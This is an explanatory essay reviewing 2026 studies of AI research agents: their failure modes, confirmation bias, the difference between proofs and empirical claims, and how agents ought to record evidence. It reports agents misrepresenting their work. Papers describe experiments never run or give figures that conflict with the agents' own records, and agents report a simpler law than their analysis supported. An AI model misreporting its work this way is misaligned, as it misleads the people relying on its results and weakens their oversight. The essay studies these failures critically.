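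The agent had to explain which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces favors. In one run, it gave a textbook mechanism a probability of 50%, which fell to 14% after testing. It then proposed a refined version with a probability of 58%, which fell to 18%. When the same language model ran with an ordinary planning scaffold, 83% of its coded steps were tests and none updated a stated belief.

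So a scaffold appears able to change how an agent handles evidence. But the comparison used only three runs of each kind and did not test whether the new scaffold led to more accurate conclusions. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 70% ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested those hypotheses hard enough.

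Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined 800 complete research projects by eight combinations of model and scaffold, some using recent models such as Claude Opus 4.8. They identified 45 kinds of failure that recurred across the combinations. In their view, all the agents lack the habit of checking their conclusions against results and revising the ones that do not hold up. An AI judge did most of the labelling here too, but it could inspect the agents' code and data. This access matters because some failures leave no sign in a report, such as a claim that the agent's own code does not support. On 50 projects that experts had also labelled, the judge found 81% of the failures that the experts found, compared with 64% for a model that read only the transcript.

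In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, with six days and $3,000 for each. The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed hypotheses similar to the human authors', but rejected them based on small or artificial datasets. They also presented negative results as substantive findings, although their tests were too weak to detect an effect reliably. When AI reviewers criticized a study's design, the agents added caveats but did not change it.

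The human authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They knew that an AI had written the papers, which could have made them score more harshly, and two papers are a small sample. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested still newer models on 15 open problems, mostly from scientists with ties to American national laboratories. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that conflicted with its own records.

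Newer models did better on integrity. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 passed on none of their papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed on four of 15. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six and GPT-6 Astra on 11. This looks like real progress, though GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have scored its own papers too high. The standard was strict, since a single failed item failed the whole paper.

Models of similar age can also differ greatly in confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found an effect of 42 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Sol and no detectable effect in Claude Opus 5.

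### Completing a task and supporting a general claim

Agents can still be very good at research tasks with a clear measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues list several on which agents beat human experts, such as finding ways to train a small language model faster. A program scores each attempt, so the agent can try one change after another and keep whatever helps.

Suppose an agent finds a setting that makes one model train 10% faster. If the measurement is accurate, the agent has completed its task, even if its reasoning was careless. The claim that this setting speeds up training in general needs more support, because it assumes that models and datasets the agent never tried resemble those it tested.

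The way the agent searched also matters. If it tried 100 useless settings, and each had a 5% chance of looking helpful by luck, about five would look helpful. The agent could describe the best of these accurately and still be wrong that it works. King therefore insists that anyone assessing such a result should consider the complete search, including the analyses the agent discarded.

An agent can also find good evidence and then set it aside. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) put agents in simulated worlds with slightly altered laws of physics. In one world, drag grew with speed to the power 1.6. One agent's analysis gave a power of about 1.54, but it reported the familiar law that drag is proportional to speed, because that law was simpler. The agent's predictions still passed the test. All five runs in this world predicted well, but only one recovered the true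 law.

Agents sometimes rejected a law they knew. In another world, gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2, and agents found the right power in four of five runs. One of them noticed that the orbit slowly rotated, which would not happen under the familiar law. Chauhan had completed only about a third of the planned runs, so these counts are preliminary. They suggest that agents are more willing to abandon a textbook law when it makes a visibly wrong prediction than when it fits a little worse.

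### Why proofs are different

In September 2026, AI solved a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. A mathematical proof supports its conclusion in a way that observations cannot, so this success does not show that AI can be trusted with every kind of evidence.

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Forty successes in a row did not prove that the next value would be prime, just as the chicken's thousand breakfasts did not prove that it would be fed again. A proof about all whole numbers derives the result for every number from stated axioms instead of extrapolating from a sample. It therefore doesn't depend on nature being stable, and no future event can make the theorem false.

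An agent's habits also matter less when a computer can check the final product. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepts the proof or reports the errors within seconds. If the proof passes, the theorem follows, even if the agent ignored evidence and pursued dozens of bad ideas.

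Claims about new battery materials are hard to check. Calculating whether a material is stable takes hours and gives only an approximate answer. Trying to make it can take months, and scientists still have to interpret the result. Even a clear success covers only a few samples from one laboratory. Concluding that other samples will behave the same way requires induction, and the strength of that inference depends partly on how carefully the agent looked for conditions under which they would not.

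Fauriat adds that deduction has assumptions of its own, in its axioms and idealizations. The angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180°. A surveyor who uses this theorem assumes that the ground is close enough to flat, which is reasonable for a field. But a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round the world from each other, has angles that add up to 270°. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the Earth's surface is curved. An AI system can prove a theorem without assuming anything about nature, but anyone who uses the theorem to predict something has to make such assumptions.

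### What an agent should report

Suppose an agent analyses the imaginary hospital's records and concludes that 40% of feverish patients have sepsis. King would want it to produce a machine-readable record of the hypothesis, the evidence, the reasons for choosing each experiment, the analyses, every change in probability and the remaining uncertainty. The record should also show how much the conclusion depends on the prior probabilities. For a physical experiment, it should include both what the agent ordered and what happened, since a robot instructed to dispense 100 microlitres may dispense less if a tube is blocked.

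A detailed record makes errors easier to find. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used separate AI agents to compare a report's claims with the research record, and the agents caught more false claims when the record was well organized. The paper cautions that this measures how well the agents detect errors in the record, not whether the science is correct.

King hopes that automated laboratories will test each conclusion and feed the result back into the system's beliefs. He distinguishes three standards for such tests. A result is repeatable if the same laboratory gets it again under the same conditions. It is reproducible if it holds after a change of laboratory, operator or equipment, and robust if the conclusion holds across a relevant range of conditions. Eve, Adam's successor, helped to test published claims about cancer, using breast-cancer cells. The tests gave significant evidence of repeatability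 for 43 claims, but of reproducibility or robustness for only 22.

The hospital's 40% figure could be repeatable without being robust, because it would fall to 10% when the new virus arrived. Repeating the same analysis would not reveal this weakness. King warns that a robot can repeat a systematic error very precisely, so he wants tests in different laboratories with different equipment.

Bisht and colleagues regard today's agents as useful collaborators but argue that developers have not built them for autonomous discovery in the natural sciences. Language models learn from published papers, which leave out most failed experiments and abandoned ideas, so their training data contains few examples of when to give up on a hypothesis. Later training also pushes their answers towards what most people already think. When the team asked 12 models from four providers for hypotheses, the answers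 were similar. Agreement among several such agents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among scientists who think differently from one another. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the audit by Ríos-García and colleagues, which the paper cites in support, so the two papers are not fully independent.

Bisht and colleagues recommend that agents keep a lasting record of their beliefs and revise it as an investigation proceeds. *EvoSCM* (2026) similarly stores an agent's beliefs as a causal model that changes when new evidence contradicts it. Bisht and colleagues also want a central registry for all hypotheses that AI systems generate. If the hospital's agent had to register each hypothesis before testing it, readers could see how many it had tried before it arrived at the 40% figure. Registration would be a good remedy for the problem of the 100 useless settings, but it would not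 reveal the virus, because an agent can register a hypothesis without mentioning the conditions on which it depends.

Fauriat is concerned about those unmentioned conditions. Automated systems produce, validate and deploy predictions much faster than people could, so people have fewer chances to question an assumption. A doctor who spent a month reading the fever records by hand might well have asked what infections those patients had. An agent could finish the same work in minutes, and a second agent could approve it, before anyone thought to ask.

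Fauriat would want the agent to distinguish the rigour of its calculation from the case for its choice of variables, because the calculation cannot justify that choice. He recommends a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a conclusion has turned out to be wrong and try to explain why. For the 40% figure, the explanation might be a new virus, a new definition of sepsis or a change in which patients come to the hospital.

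The agent could test some of these possibilities straight away, for example by comparing winters with and without a flu epidemic, much as Eulig's check tests an explanation under neighbouring conditions. For those it cannot test yet, it could state when the hospital should stop trusting the figure. It might write that all the records come from winters without an epidemic, and that staff should stop using the figure if three or fewer of the next 30 feverish patients have sepsis.
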